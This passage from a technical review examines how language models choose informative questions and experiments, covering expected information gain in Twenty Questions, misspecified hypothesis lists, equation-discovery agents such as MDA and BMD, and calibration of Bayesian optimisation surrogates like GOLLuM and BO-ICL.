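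| BED-LLM, model's judgement | The model picks from the same candidates | 39% |
| BED-LLM, no filter | Highest EIG on raw hypotheses | 27% |

The bottom four rows each change one part of the system. Without the filter, the full EIG calculation did slightly worse than no calculation. Part of the filter's benefit probably comes from better final guesses, since those are drawn from the same list. But the version in which the model picks questions by judgement also has the filter and is 32 points behind BED-LLM, so calculating EIG clearly helps. Subtracting the noise term adds another 13 points and requires no extra calls to the model. BED-LLM still took about two and a half hours for the animal games on one model, compared with 26 minutes for direct prompting.

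In a second task, the system could ask five multiple-choice questions to learn a user's taste in films. A language model played 200 users, using written profiles based on real ratings, and also graded the recommendations. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from direct prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user came from different model families. This is modest evidence that the method tolerates an imperfect outcome model. However, real users and experimental subjects such as yeast may differ from the model's expectations in ways that another language model does not.

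### Training a model to ask directly

Amortised design, as in deep adaptive design, moves the calculation for choosing experiments into training. For a language model, the training program takes an unfinished game, has the model write several questions, scores them, and makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring ones.

In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) compute the score from the beliefs of the model they are training, which they sample and filter as in BED-LLM. They add a reward of 5 for a question that identifies the target and a penalty of 1 for each question that doesn't. On animals and plants, two categories kept out of training, training with these rewards more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model. A model twice that size gained only 4.2 and 1.8 percentage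 points. Both models ran at least 25 times faster than BED-LLM. No run separated the information reward from the reward for winning, so it is unclear how much the EIG contributed.

*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score using probabilities from outside the model being trained. The prior is a fixed list of 200 equally likely animals, and GPT-5 supplies the probability of "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each animal and question. The trained model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, writes out its reasoning before each question, and the reward applies to both the reasoning and the question. It identified 43% of animals that were not training targets (though they were on the list of 200) and 41% of plants. It also had a higher success rate than the untrained model on celebrities and countries. Since GPT-5 is a much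 stronger model than Gemma, some of this gain may come from GPT-5's knowledge and not from keeping the beliefs separate from the trained model.

BED-LLM did less well in these newer comparisons. Kriz and colleagues found that it improved only modestly on the untrained model with reasoning, and Hartmann and colleagues found that it did worse than the untrained 14-billion-parameter model on animals. Choudhury and colleagues had reported a rise from 8% to 63% on animals for a model similar in size to the smaller ones, so size alone does not explain the difference. Both later teams were testing a competitor to their own method, and implementation details may matter a great deal.

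A trained questioner can also learn to look ahead. Kriz and colleagues built a game with 32 diseases and 25 tests, in which one test reveals nothing about the disease but shows which eight of the others are informative. Running it is like staining ordinary yeast to find out what the dye colours mean. A model rewarded for information over two steps learned to start with this test and identified 75% of diseases after five tests, compared with 30% for a model rewarded one step at a time. The researchers trained each version only once. Looking ahead helped very little in ordinary Twenty Questions.

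Transfer to medicine is harder to judge. Both teams used MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient. After training on Twenty Questions, Hartmann and colleagues' smaller model rose from 46.7% to 47.6% accuracy, and their larger model did not change. Kriz and colleagues report bigger gains, but for a separate model trained on guessing games about diseases. After this model asked five questions, GPT-5 read the conversation and chose a diagnosis. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin diseases absent from training (four more correct cases out of 95) and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties outside the training games (five more out of 92). Its Brier score also improved, which suggests that the questions brought out better evidence, but that score does not measure the questioner's own calibration.

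### Errors in the beliefs behind the reward

If a reward is based on mistaken beliefs, training teaches the questioner to act on them. Kriz and colleagues showed this by training one model with a list of 100 mammals and another with 100 varied animals, then having both play games about animals in general. Under the mammal list, "Is it a mammal?" has an EIG of about zero, although it is a very good opening question when the target could be any animal. The model trained on mammals identified 17% of the animals, while the other identified 41%. The mammal-trained model did worse even when the target was a mammal, perhaps because the varied list had taught the other model a wider range of distinguishing features.

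The effect of a wrong prior depends on the form of the reward. Suppose the list says that 90% of animals are mammals, but only half of the actual targets are. Asking whether the target is a mammal then yields 1 bit, but a reward equal to the EIG under the list gives the question only 0.47. A second kind of reward uses the answer received and equals the logarithm of how much more probable that answer was given the true target than under the list. It averages 1.74 bits. Kriz and colleagues derive the excess of 0.74, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers and the one the list predicts. The second reward therefore overvalues questions whose answers the list predicts wrongly. In their tests, the EIG reward led to more identified animals than the second reward (43% against 34%) but fewer celebrities (17% against 23%).

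When the reward comes from the model being trained, as in Hartmann and colleagues' method, each update changes both the questions and the beliefs that score them, so the score can rise without any improvement in the questions. Kriz and colleagues show this mathematically but do not measure the size of the effect in practice. Freezing the beliefs before training prevents this, but any errors in them then remain throughout training.

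### Do good questions require coherent beliefs?

Kobalczyk and colleagues argue that asking a good question requires a model to reason about its own uncertainty, and suspect that many models cannot. Combined with the findings of Choudhury and colleagues, the argument runs as follows:

1. A good question is one whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty the most.
2. That expectation only has a definite value relative to a joint distribution over hypotheses and answers.
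3. A language model's raw statements do not form one joint distribution, and they often contradict what it has already been told.
4. So a model will ask good questions only if something first makes its beliefs coherent.

There is good evidence that raw beliefs are incoherent, at least in the models tested. The drop from 71% to 27% without the filter is much stronger evidence than the individual examples of contradictions. But BED-LLM's six models date from 2024, and newer ones may keep better track of a conversation. Questioners that ask more informative questions also tend to win more games, although the one trained by Kriz and colleagues had the highest success rate on celebrities but not the highest EIG.

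However, a questioner need not have the joint distribution that defines a question's value. A trained questioner has no list of hypotheses, just as people can catch a ball without solving equations of motion. Kriz and colleagues also tested what their trained model could predict about a hidden object after asking five questions of its own. When choosing among four labels for the object's attributes, it was right only 30% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The objects were unlike the animals it had trained on, so this is weak evidence about its beliefs in familiar games. Still, it suggests that a model can learn to ask useful questions without being able to predict much from the answers.

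Training on a coherent model does not guarantee improvement either. The mammal list and GPT-5's probabilities formed a coherent model with exact updating by Bayes' rule, but training on it made the questioner worse because the list did not match the real world.

None of these experiments shows that the beliefs are calibrated. BED-LLM uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every EIG would not have changed the games it played. In one game, Choudhury and colleagues found that five questions ranked in the same order with 10 sampled hypotheses as with 85, even though the scores were still changing. A small sample was therefore enough to recover the model's own ranking, but that ranking could still be wrong. The benefit of subtracting the noise term is better evidence, because it means that the model can distinguish questions with clear answers from vague ones. This discrimination would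 remain even if all the probabilities were somewhat too extreme.

Choudhury and colleagues do not report two calibration checks that would have been easy to run. The first is whether the answer was "yes" about 70% of the time when the forecast was 70%. Each game produces up to 20 forecasts of the next answer, so 100 games could provide up to 2,000 for each model and category. The second is whether the hypotheses are right as often as their weights imply. Equal weights on 15 names imply that each is right one time in 15, but if the list contains the target only 60% of the time, each is right one time in 25 on average.

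The exact number of bits a question is expected to yield hardly matters in Twenty Questions, because every question uses one turn and the player has to ask something. A laboratory can decide that even the best experiment on its list isn't worth the money, and it needs a roughly accurate estimate of the bits to make that decision.

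## When the true explanation is missing from the candidates

A system can only weigh the explanations on its list. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among them, so their probabilities add up to 1 even if they are all false. A probability model is misspecified when the true process is not among those it allows. BED-LLM can replace a bad list of names by sampling new ones that fit the earlier answers. A laboratory system first has to discover that its list is inadequate, and choosing experiments by EIG can steer it away from the experiments that would reveal the problem.

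### A backup gene that nobody listed

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, that yeast needs gene X to make lysine and that it does not. The truth is a third possibility, that gene Y can take over from gene X, but only in flasks that get plenty of oxygen. Oxygen varies from flask to flask, so the two-flask test is positive (growth only with lysine) 60% of the time. The table compares this test with one that measures whether gene Y becomes more active when gene X is missing.

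| Result | If needed (listed) | If not needed (listed) | If gene Y takes over (true, unlisted) | EIG with two hypotheses | EIG with all three, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-flask test is positive | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.531 bits | 0.360 bits |
| Gene Y is more active | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.479 bits |

The system runs the two-flask test 20 times and gets 12 positive results. Each positive multiplies the odds that yeast needs gene X by nine and each negative divides them by nine, so the final odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. The system now assigns a 99.98% probability to a false hypothesis. That hypothesis predicted about 18 positives, and if it were true, 12 or fewer would occur only about once in 2,400 sets of 20 tests. The system favors it because the other listed hypothesis fits the results even worse.

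In general, as results accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the listed hypothesis whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true frequencies. Here the divergence is 0.45 bits per test for "needed" and 1.08 for "not needed". Only the difference between these values affects the posterior, so the posterior does not show whether both hypotheses fit poorly. The favored hypothesis also depends on the experiments the laboratory runs. In well-aerated flasks, gene Y would always take over, only 10% of tests would be positive, and the system would become certain that yeast does not need gene X.

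EIG makes this worse in two ways. First, the gene Y test scores zero because both listed hypotheses predict the same result, so the system never runs it, even though it would rank first if the list of hypotheses were complete. Second, the EIG of another two-flask test falls from 0.531 bits to 0.0004 after the 20 results, so no experiment looks worth running.

The calculated gain can also have the wrong sign. EIG is never negative, so the system expected all 20 tests to help, but the data made its forecasts worse. At the start it forecast a positive result with probability 0.5, for an average logarithmic penalty of 1 bit. It now forecasts 0.9 for a result that occurs 60% of the time, which raises the average penalty to 1.42 bits.

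### How the Model Discovery Agent extends its list

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes a system (MDA) that looks for signs of a bad list and then adds to it. Its hypotheses are equations with unknown constants. A typical one is the Michaelis–Menten law for the speed of an enzyme reaction,

speed = kEC/(K + C),

where E is the amount of enzyme, C is the concentration of the substance it acts on, and k and K are constants. The speed rises with C but levels off once the enzyme is fully occupied.

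In MDA, the language model only proposes the form of each equation. Numerical routines fit the constants to the data, compute a weight for each equation, choose the next experiment and make the predictions. In BED-LLM, by contrast, the language model also supplied the probabilities. After each experiment, MDA checks how well its top-ranked equation predicts the measurements. If the error is too large, MDA prompts the language model for new equations, giving it the data and, in the chemistry tasks, the errors of the current equations. It then fits the new equations to all the data and, if the list is too long, drops the lowest-weighted equations from the list.

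Ideally, an equation's weight is proportional to its evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the values its constants might take. This average penalizes equations with unnecessary constants, because most settings of those constants fit badly. For chemistry and glucose, Murphy uses a faster approximation, the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = N log(RSS/N) + C log N,

where N is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of squared errors (scaled by the expected noise) and C is now the number of constants. The weight is proportional to e^(−BIC/2). With 25 measurements, an extra constant pays for itself if it cuts the squared error by 12%. If one equation has half the squared error of a rival with the same number of constants, it gets about 5,800 times the weight. The weights therefore approach certainty quickly, whether or not the list contains the truth.

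To choose an experiment ξ, MDA maximizes the disagreement between the equations' predictions:

score(ξ) = Σ w(m) [μ(m, ξ) − μ̄(ξ)]² / σ².

Here w(m) is the weight of equation m, μ(m, ξ) is its predicted result, μ̄(ξ) is the weighted average prediction and σ² is the noise variance. This score is a substitute for the EIG about which equation is right and takes less computation, but it has no upper limit. An equation with 1% of the weight can therefore dominate the choice of experiment if its predictions are extreme enough, even though finding out whether it is true yields at most 0.08 bits on average. This may be useful when the other 99% of the weight is on wrong equations.

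### Results on enzymes, glucose and neurons

Murphy tested MDA on three sets of simulated experiments, with GPT-5.6 Luna proposing the equations. The first set, ChemBench, contains 57 enzyme reactions and comes from *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026). MDA sets seven conditions, such as temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances, and measures the reaction's speed. It starts with three measurements and chooses 22 more. Murphy reports that MDA needed substantially fewer experiments to predict speeds well under new conditions than Kabra and colleagues' system or a language model that predicted directly from the data.

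One run shows how the list can mislead. After eight measurements, a single equation had more than 90% of the weight and seemed to fit well, so MDA cut its list from 14 equations to six. After 15 measurements the fit was no longer good enough, and three newly proposed equations entered the list. The prediction error fell sharply once one of them replaced the earlier favourite.

New proposals do not always help. For a reaction whose speed depends on a simple power of the concentration, after 15 measurements MDA had settled on an equation in which the speed levels off. Its error was 0.115, above the benchmark's pass mark of 0.05, while LLM-AutoSciLab's was 0.018. On a more complicated law with an inhibitor and a temperature effect, MDA's error was 0.033 and LLM-AutoSciLab's was 0.750.

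GlucoseBench simulates 30 patients with type 1 diabetes. MDA is given two six-hour episodes per patient, chooses the meals and insulin doses for four more, and then predicts glucose levels in 12 new episodes. The simulator has 13 hidden variables, while MDA's equations may have at most six, so its list of candidates can never contain the true process. It still predicted much better than the other methods did from the same number of episodes. A list of wrong candidates can therefore be good enough for prediction, even though none of its probabilities is for the true explanation.

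NeuronBench has six simulated neurons, each with a budget of ten experiments. Each experiment applies electrical pulses to a neuron and returns 20 noisy voltage readings. The simulated neurons, like real ones, fire somewhat randomly because the channels in their membranes open and close at random. Murphy compared versions of MDA that included this randomness with versions that allowed only for measurement noise, using the same proposed mechanisms and data for all of them. On one neuron, the error was 0.38 with the randomness included and 7.41 without it. Reweighting the candidates cannot correct a wrong assumption that they all share, such as the assumption that measurement noise is the only source of randomness.

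In all three benchmarks, Murphy also tried to separate the value of MDA's experiments from the value of its predictions. He had a language model predict the results directly in two versions, one using experiments it chose itself and the other using MDA's experiments. The gap between the two versions measures the value of MDA's choices, because the predictor is the same in both. But Murphy bases his conclusions on MDA's lead over both versions rather than on this gap. MDA's lead over the second version cannot come from better experiments, because MDA and the language model used the same data, so at least part of MDA's advantage comes from fitting explicit equations. On ChemBench, he also found some evidence that MDA's experiments beat random ones.

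### What a predictive check can detect

MDA's check divides each prediction error by the size of the measured result and takes the median over the experiments so far. It works well when a wrong equation shifts nearly every reading, as often happens in the chemistry tasks, where the noise is only 1%. The median keeps a few bad readings from triggering new proposals, but Murphy acknowledges it can also delay the response to a single informative failure.

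A check on the median error would miss the backup gene. If the system forecasts a 0.9 chance of a positive result in each of 20 tests, its error is 0.1 for each positive and 0.9 for each negative. The median error is therefore 0.1 whether 12 tests are positive or 18. An ordinary calibration check would reveal the problem by comparing the 12 observed positives with the 18 forecast, and it doesn't require knowing the missing explanation.

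A check can find a misfit only in experiments that have been run. If every flask happened to be short of oxygen, 90% of the two-flask tests would be positive, so the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated even though the hypothesis behind them was false. The gene Y test would expose the error, but its EIG is zero because all the listed hypotheses predict the same result. A laboratory could reserve part of its budget for experiments like this, since a surprising result would count against every hypothesis on the list.

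A failed check also does not show what caused the failure. Contaminated flasks, underestimated noise and a missing mechanism can all produce large errors, and a language model asked for a new mechanism may well propose one that fits the effects of contamination. Because simulated equipment does not break, the benchmarks hardly test this problem.

The system fits new equations to the same data that showed the old ones were inadequate, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The language model doesn't compute the weights, but it can influence them by setting the range of values that each constant may take, sometimes after seeing the data. If it narrows the ranges of three constants tenfold each around values that already fit, the evidence for that equation increases a thousandfold while its predictions stay the same. BIC avoids this problem. Murphy suggests fixing the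 ranges beforehand or scoring new equations only on later data. He claims that MDA predicts accurately, but not that it gives calibrated probabilities that a mechanism is true.

Another safeguard is to give some probability to "none of the above", which MDA does not do. Suppose the yeast system had assigned 1% to a vague third hypothesis under which every result has probability 0.5. After the same 20 tests, that hypothesis would have a probability of 87%. This would indicate that the system's list was probably inadequate, but not what to add. The same problem could arise for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would average its predictions over many theories, if the true theory is not among them.

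### Information about an equation and about its constants

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system, BMD, that adds candidates after every experiment rather than only after a failed check. Each time, Claude Opus 5.5 is given the weights and errors of the current equations and proposes three new ones. BMD keeps the 12 equations with the most evidence, and every fifth round the language model can nominate up to two discarded equations for another try. In three of the four benchmarks, the researchers withheld the variables' names and the task description so that the language model could not simply recall a textbook formula.

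BMD also values experiments differently. Write m for the form of the equation, c for its constants and I for mutual information. The EIG about both together splits into two parts:

EIG(ξ) = I(y; m | ξ) + I(y; c | m, ξ).

The first part is information about which form is right, and the second is about the constants within each form. When one form has nearly all the weight, the first part is close to zero, but the second remains positive as long as the constants are uncertain. The system therefore still has a reason to experiment, and it may find a misfit while measuring the constants. Both parts are calculated on the assumption that the true form is among the candidates.

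The researchers tested the two parts on several benchmarks, including BoxingGym, which Gandhi and colleagues released in 2025 and which Murphy also uses. BoxingGym simulates simple experiments in fields from psychology to ecology. In one, an agent chooses the ages at which to measure dugongs (sea cows) and has to learn how their length depends on age. The agent receives noisy results, and BMD's score depends on how well it predicts results for new inputs. In another benchmark, ForceBench, the task is to find the force law that governs the motion of simulated objects. The table gives final prediction errors from an early comparison, as multiples of the error with the full EIG.

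| How the system chose experiments | ChemBench | BoxingGym | ForceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EIG | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Information about the form only | 1.3 | 1.1 | 93 |
| Information about the constants only | 1.1 | 1.7 | 41 |
| Random choice | 2.0 | 5.6 | 409 |

This comparison changes only the rule for choosing experiments and keeps the fitting and prediction methods fixed, so it shows more clearly how much good choices help. The versions started from different lists, which may explain some of the differences. The very large ratios on ForceBench are less impressive than they look because all the errors there were tiny. In a later comparison on ForceBench, the other rules had nearly caught up by the end.

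Yuh and colleagues report that BMD had a lower final error on all four benchmarks than direct prediction by a language model or earlier scientific agents. They also say that Gandhi and colleagues found that adding a statistical model to a language model did not consistently help on BoxingGym. BMD may have done better because of how it fits and compares equations, and because it uses a newer language model.

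To test whether weighing the evidence numerically helps when the true form is among the candidates, the researchers ran 217 trials with a list of 12 forms that included it. The form with the most evidence was the true one in 84.8% of trials, while Claude picked the true one in 79.3%. The advantage of using the evidence came from BoxingGym and ForceBench. On NewtonBench, a set of altered physical laws, Claude picked the true form in 63 of 70 trials, while the form with the most evidence was the true one in 55.

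### Whether the resulting probabilities are calibrated

BMD's weights give little information about whether its list of candidate equations is complete. In six early runs on one simulated enzyme reaction, wrong equations shared 100% of the weight until the right kind of equation entered the list, after five to 18 rounds. It then immediately received more than 99.9999%. Yuh and colleagues state that BMD's uncertainty estimates are conditional on the current list.

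They also checked the calibration of the system's numerical predictions in one of these runs. Intervals that should have contained 90% of new results contained only 77% when the system chose experiments by EIG, compared with 90% when it chose them at random. With EIG, the intervals were about 29% narrower and the predictions had a slightly better logarithmic score, but the system was overconfident. This single run shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

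A list of candidates can include the right equation and still give almost no probability to the true values of its constants. In another early test, Yuh and colleagues supplied the correct form for a difficult reaction in which one constant was 50. In 27 fits, the median estimate of that constant ranged from about 11 to 28, and none of the 90% probability intervals contained the true value. Supplying the true constants reduced the typical error from 0.031 to about 0.00001. BMD's standard prior for positive constants gives values above 50 a probability of about 1 in 22,000. If these fits used the same prior, that would explain part of the failure.

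### Seeking disagreement without probabilities

LLM-AutoSciLab, which MDA and BMD use as a baseline, chooses experiments without computing a posterior. A small language model writes many candidate mechanisms, and the program groups them into families until new samples stop changing the mix of families. A larger model then picks a leading hypothesis, some alternatives and the conditions worth exploring. The system runs the experiment where the candidates' predictions differ most. It refits the leading mechanism to resampled versions of the data, and once the fits agree well enough, it switches to experiments that refine that mechanism.

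The rule does not weight the candidates by probability, so the system would still look for experiments on which they disagree even if one candidate had 99.98% of the probability. But it would overlook the gene Y test if its language models never proposed a backup gene, because the other candidates would all predict the same result.

Kabra and colleagues compared it with Bayesian experimental design on ChemBench, using GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how often each recovered the right equation.

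| Difficulty | Bayesian experimental design | LLM-AutoSciLab |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (standard mechanisms) | 78% | 56% |
| Medium (combinations) | 19% | 22% |
| Hard (beyond the standard library) | 0% | 43% |

They attribute the Bayesian method's collapse to its limited set of candidate models. We would expect such a collapse if the method does well when the true model is among the candidates and badly when it is missing. But the published percentages are only possible if the Bayesian method was scored on 38 tasks, just three of them hard, and LLM-AutoSciLab on 57, including 21 hard ones. The Bayesian method's 0% on hard tasks is therefore very weak evidence. On medium tasks, where both methods had about 26 attempts, they did almost equally well.

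LLM-AutoSciLab scored lower in an independent evaluation than in the original one. Kabra and colleagues report that it recovered the right equation in 67.6% of NewtonBench tasks. Yuh and colleagues found that it never recovered the exact form on that benchmark, although it often chose a more general equation that included the true one as a special case. Yuh and colleagues used a stricter test of equivalence and hid the variables' names. Hiding the names would make the tasks much harder if the original success depended on recognizing familiar physics.

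### Wrong forecasts on a complete list

An incomplete list is one kind of misspecification. Another is a list of the right hypotheses with inaccurate predictions. *MECHVAR* (Guo, 2026) tests this second kind for a rule like MDA's, which picks the experiment with the largest weighted variance between predictions. If the noise is the same for every hypothesis and experiment, this rule always agrees with a criterion that the statisticians George Box and William Hill proposed in 1967. When the predictions lie close together, it also ranks experiments the same way as EIG. For 100 hypotheses and 200 experiments, it takes about 10 microseconds to compute, compared with 58 milliseconds for EIG.

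The system is meant to find out why a change to a machine-learning model improved its score, but the stress test uses synthetic tasks. Each has five possible mechanisms, ten experiments and a budget of four. The initial evidence often favours a wrong mechanism. Guo either added random errors to the predicted result of every experiment under every mechanism, or made the real noise larger than the system assumed. The table shows how often each rule identified the true mechanism in 1,250 tasks per condition. "Favourite first" means choosing the experiment that best separates the leading mechanism from the average of the others.

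| Condition | Random | Favourite first | EIG | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts | 95.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderately wrong forecasts | 75.3% | 91.1% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| Badly wrong forecasts | 50.3% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| Three times the assumed noise | 73.8% | 92.1% | 94.2% | 94.7% |

EIG does 35 percentage points worse with bad forecasts, while the three informed rules never differ by more than about three points in any condition. The differences between EIG and the variance rule are too small to distinguish from chance. A laboratory would therefore gain much more from improving its forecasts than from switching between these rules. Using an informed rule still helps when the forecasts are wrong, since EIG beats random choice by 19 points with moderate errors and by 14 with large ones.

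These percentages do not show how confident the system was when it picked the wrong mechanism. The true mechanism was also always one of the five, so the advantage over random choice may not carry over to an incomplete list. All three informed rules would give the gene Y test a score of zero, whereas random choice would sometimes select it.

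## Language models joined to a statistical model for optimising experiments

The gene X tests and the equation-finding systems were meant to establish what is true. Many laboratories instead want the best result, such as the highest yield from a chemical reaction, and will accept not knowing why it works. The standard method is Bayesian optimisation, which alternates between two steps. First, a surrogate model, a fast statistical model fitted to the results so far, predicts the result of each untested experiment and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Then an acquisition function combines each prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score.

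This requires stricter calibration than Twenty Questions did, where only the order of the scores mattered. An optimiser weighs predicted yields against uncertainties, so it can pick a different experiment just because all the uncertainties are too small.

### A Gaussian process as the surrogate

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the candidates' unknown yields as correlated quantities with bell-curve distributions. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between any two candidates' yields according to how similar the candidates' descriptions are.

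Suppose the catalysts in a pool have yields that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The laboratory tests one and gets 70%. For another catalyst, whose correlation with the tested one is ρ, the prediction μ and its standard deviation σ become

μ = 50 + ρ(70 − 50) and σ = 15√(1 − ρ²),

if the measurement has no noise. A close relative with ρ = 0.9 gets a prediction of 68 ± 6.5, while a distant one with ρ = 0.2 gets 54 ± 14.7. In their tutorial on the method, Yu and colleagues describe this as a state of belief that expresses ignorance through high variance wherever data are scarce.

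For a given kernel, σ depends on which catalysts the laboratory has tested but not on how surprising their yields were. If the kernel treats two catalysts as similar but they behave quite differently, the process will make wrong predictions with a small σ. Its calibration therefore depends heavily on how one describes the experiments.

### Two rules for choosing the next experiment

The upper confidence bound (UCB) is μ + λσ, where a larger λ favours uncertain candidates. Expected improvement (EI) is the average amount by which a candidate will beat the best result so far, counting zero if it falls short. If the best result so far is y* and z = (μ − y*)/σ, then

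EI = (μ − y*)Φ(z) + σφ(z),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z and φ(z) is its density at z. The table applies both rules to three untested catalysts, with a best yield so far of 70% and λ = 2. The last two columns show the scores if the system states every σ at a fifth of its correct size.

| Catalyst | Correct prediction | UCB | EI | UCB, σ too small | EI, σ too small |
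|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 ± 2 | 76 | 2.2 | 72.8 | 2.0 |
| B | 66 ± 10 | 86 | 2.3 | 70.0 | 0.02 |
| C | 50 ± 15 | 80 | 0.6 | 56.0 | 0.00 |

A laboratory that wanted to learn about the catalysts would test C, whose yield is the most uncertain. A laboratory following the greedy rule, which always takes the highest prediction, would test A. With correct uncertainties, UCB and EI both select B, because although B's predicted yield is below the current best, it has an 8% chance of exceeding 80%, and A has almost no chance of doing so. If the uncertainties are too small, both rules select A instead, and the laboratory will probably gain a couple of percentage points but miss its best chance of a large improvement.

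The system in the last two columns still ranks the uncertainties correctly, with C the most uncertain and A the least, but gets their sizes wrong. With UCB, multiplying λ by five corrects this exactly, while EI has no such setting and needs corrected uncertainties. Uneven errors are harder to correct. If the system understates σ for B alone, giving 66 ± 2, UCB will not select B at any value of λ, because A has the same uncertainty and a higher prediction.

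### GOLLuM: learning how to describe a reaction

Chemists normally work out a numerical description for each new kind of problem, which Philippe Schwaller of the Swiss university EPFL says can take six months of discussion. *GOLLuM* (Ranković and Schwaller, 2025) replaces this description with plain English. A program inserts the reagents and conditions into a written template, and a language model converts the text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The Gaussian process then computes correlations from the distances between embeddings.

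An off-the-shelf model might place two procedures close together because they use similar words, even if their yields differ. GOLLuM therefore trains the language model on the experimental results, using the objective that statisticians already use to fit the kernel. This objective, the log marginal likelihood, is

log p(y) = −½(yᵀK⁻¹y + log|K| + n log 2π),

where y lists the n observed yields relative to their mean and K holds the covariances between them. The first term penalises yields that the covariances make surprising, and the second penalises a model that spreads its predictions too widely.

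If two procedures both gave yields one standard deviation above the mean, raising their correlation from 0 to 0.9 makes this pair of results 3.7 times as likely. If one yield was one standard deviation above the mean and the other was the same distance below, the same change makes the pair about 3,500 times less likely. Training therefore moves procedures with similar results closer together and those with different results further apart. It adjusts the kernel's settings and a small set of weights added to the language model.

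The main test used Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, which attach nitrogen compounds to aromatic rings. Chemists had already measured 3,955 combinations of ingredients for five products, so running an "experiment" meant looking up a yield. Each run started with ten poor reactions, and the system then chose 50 more. The best 5% are about 40 reactions per product, and random choice would find two or three of them.

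| Description given to the Gaussian process | Share of the best 5% found | Reactions out of about 40 |
|---|---|---|
| T5 language model, untrained on the results | 24% | 10 |
| DRFP, a chemical fingerprint | 38% | 15 |
| T5 trained by GOLLuM | 43% | 17 |

Training T5, a general-purpose model from Google, therefore raised the figure from 24% to 43%. The gain over the chemists' own fingerprint is about two reactions per product.

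Ranković, Ryan-Rhys Griffiths and Schwaller published a larger evaluation in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2026, using one configuration for all 23 tasks. EPFL's *An AI capable of doubt can optimize scientific discovery* reports that 36.3% of the conditions GOLLuM tested were among the best 5%, compared with 29.7% for Bayesian optimisation with expert-designed descriptions, or about 18 against 15 in a budget of 50 experiments. GOLLuM also matched the traditional methods with over 40% fewer experiments. The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025, since revised) calls for comparisons under equal experimental budgets, because a language model adds little if a conventional Gaussian process learns as fast. On this evidence, a language model helps on average, but not on every task. In the preprint, GOLLuM came second on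 half of the 19 tasks. For example, molecular fingerprints did better at predicting solvation energy.

### Whether GOLLuM's uncertainties are calibrated

The journal article's title describes language models as "uncertainty-calibrated optimizers", and the training objective gives some reason to expect calibration. This objective, the log marginal likelihood, equals the sum of the logarithmic scores for predicting each result from the ones before it, and the logarithmic score is strictly proper. But GOLLuM trains a large number of weights on at most 60 results, so it could fit the embeddings to those results and be overconfident about new ones.

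Ranković and Schwaller measured the quality of the uncertainties by the negative log predictive density, which is the logarithmic score for a continuous quantity (lower is better). This score also rewards accuracy, so it can improve while calibration gets worse. For example, leaving out a constant, a model whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 points scores 2.80 if it predicts that standard deviation correctly. A model whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 points scores 2.49 if it predicts a standard deviation of 3. The second model has the better score, although its 90% intervals would contain only 68% of the results. Counting how many results fall inside the intervals would separate calibration from accuracy.

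Across 14 fixed descriptions, the number of good reactions found correlated at 0.92 with how far the Gaussian process could generalise relative to the typical distance between reactions. The correlation with predictive accuracy was weaker.

### BO-ICL: a prompted model as the surrogate

Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a language model, which they use as the surrogate without further training. Their system, BO-ICL, prompts the model to predict the result of a new experiment, given the five most similar past experiments and their results. The mean and standard deviation of the model's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, serve as μ and σ. To update the surrogate, the program just adds the latest result to its store of examples.

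Prompting the model about every candidate would take too many queries, so BO-ICL first has the model write a procedure that should do slightly better than the best so far. It then retrieves a varied set of similar procedures from the pool and scores only those, so a good candidate that the search misses never gets a prediction.

Ramos and colleagues measured calibration directly. They took 1,000 results for the oxidative coupling of methane, a reaction that builds larger hydrocarbons, and checked what share fell within GPT-3.5's intervals at each confidence level. They summarised the error as the area between the stated and observed shares, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. The intervals were too narrow, and the researchers fitted a correction that multiplied every standard deviation by five. They needed only 25 results to find this factor, and using up to 1,000 brought no measurable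 improvement.

They kept the factor of five for other reactions and materials, where it also improved the search, but recommend choosing a new value when the task changes substantially. A single factor can correct an overall error in size, like the one in the table of catalysts, but not the uneven error that hides catalyst B.

On a set of alloys, an older model trained only to predict text gave better-calibrated uncertainties than GPT-4o. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that instruction training harms calibration. But better calibration did not always produce a better search. On the methane data, Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as accurate as GPT-4o and better calibrated. After 30 experiments, the best procedure it had found ranked 36th on average out of about 12,800, compared with 12th for GPT-4o and 33rd for a Gaussian process. The corresponding yields differed by less than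 one percentage point, and each figure is an average of only five runs.

### The live catalyst campaigns

BO-ICL's last test, unlike GOLLuM's benchmarks, involved new laboratory work. The team looked for catalysts for the reverse water–gas shift reaction, which turns carbon dioxide and hydrogen into carbon monoxide and water. Thermodynamics limits the yield, so the team could tell when further searching was pointless.

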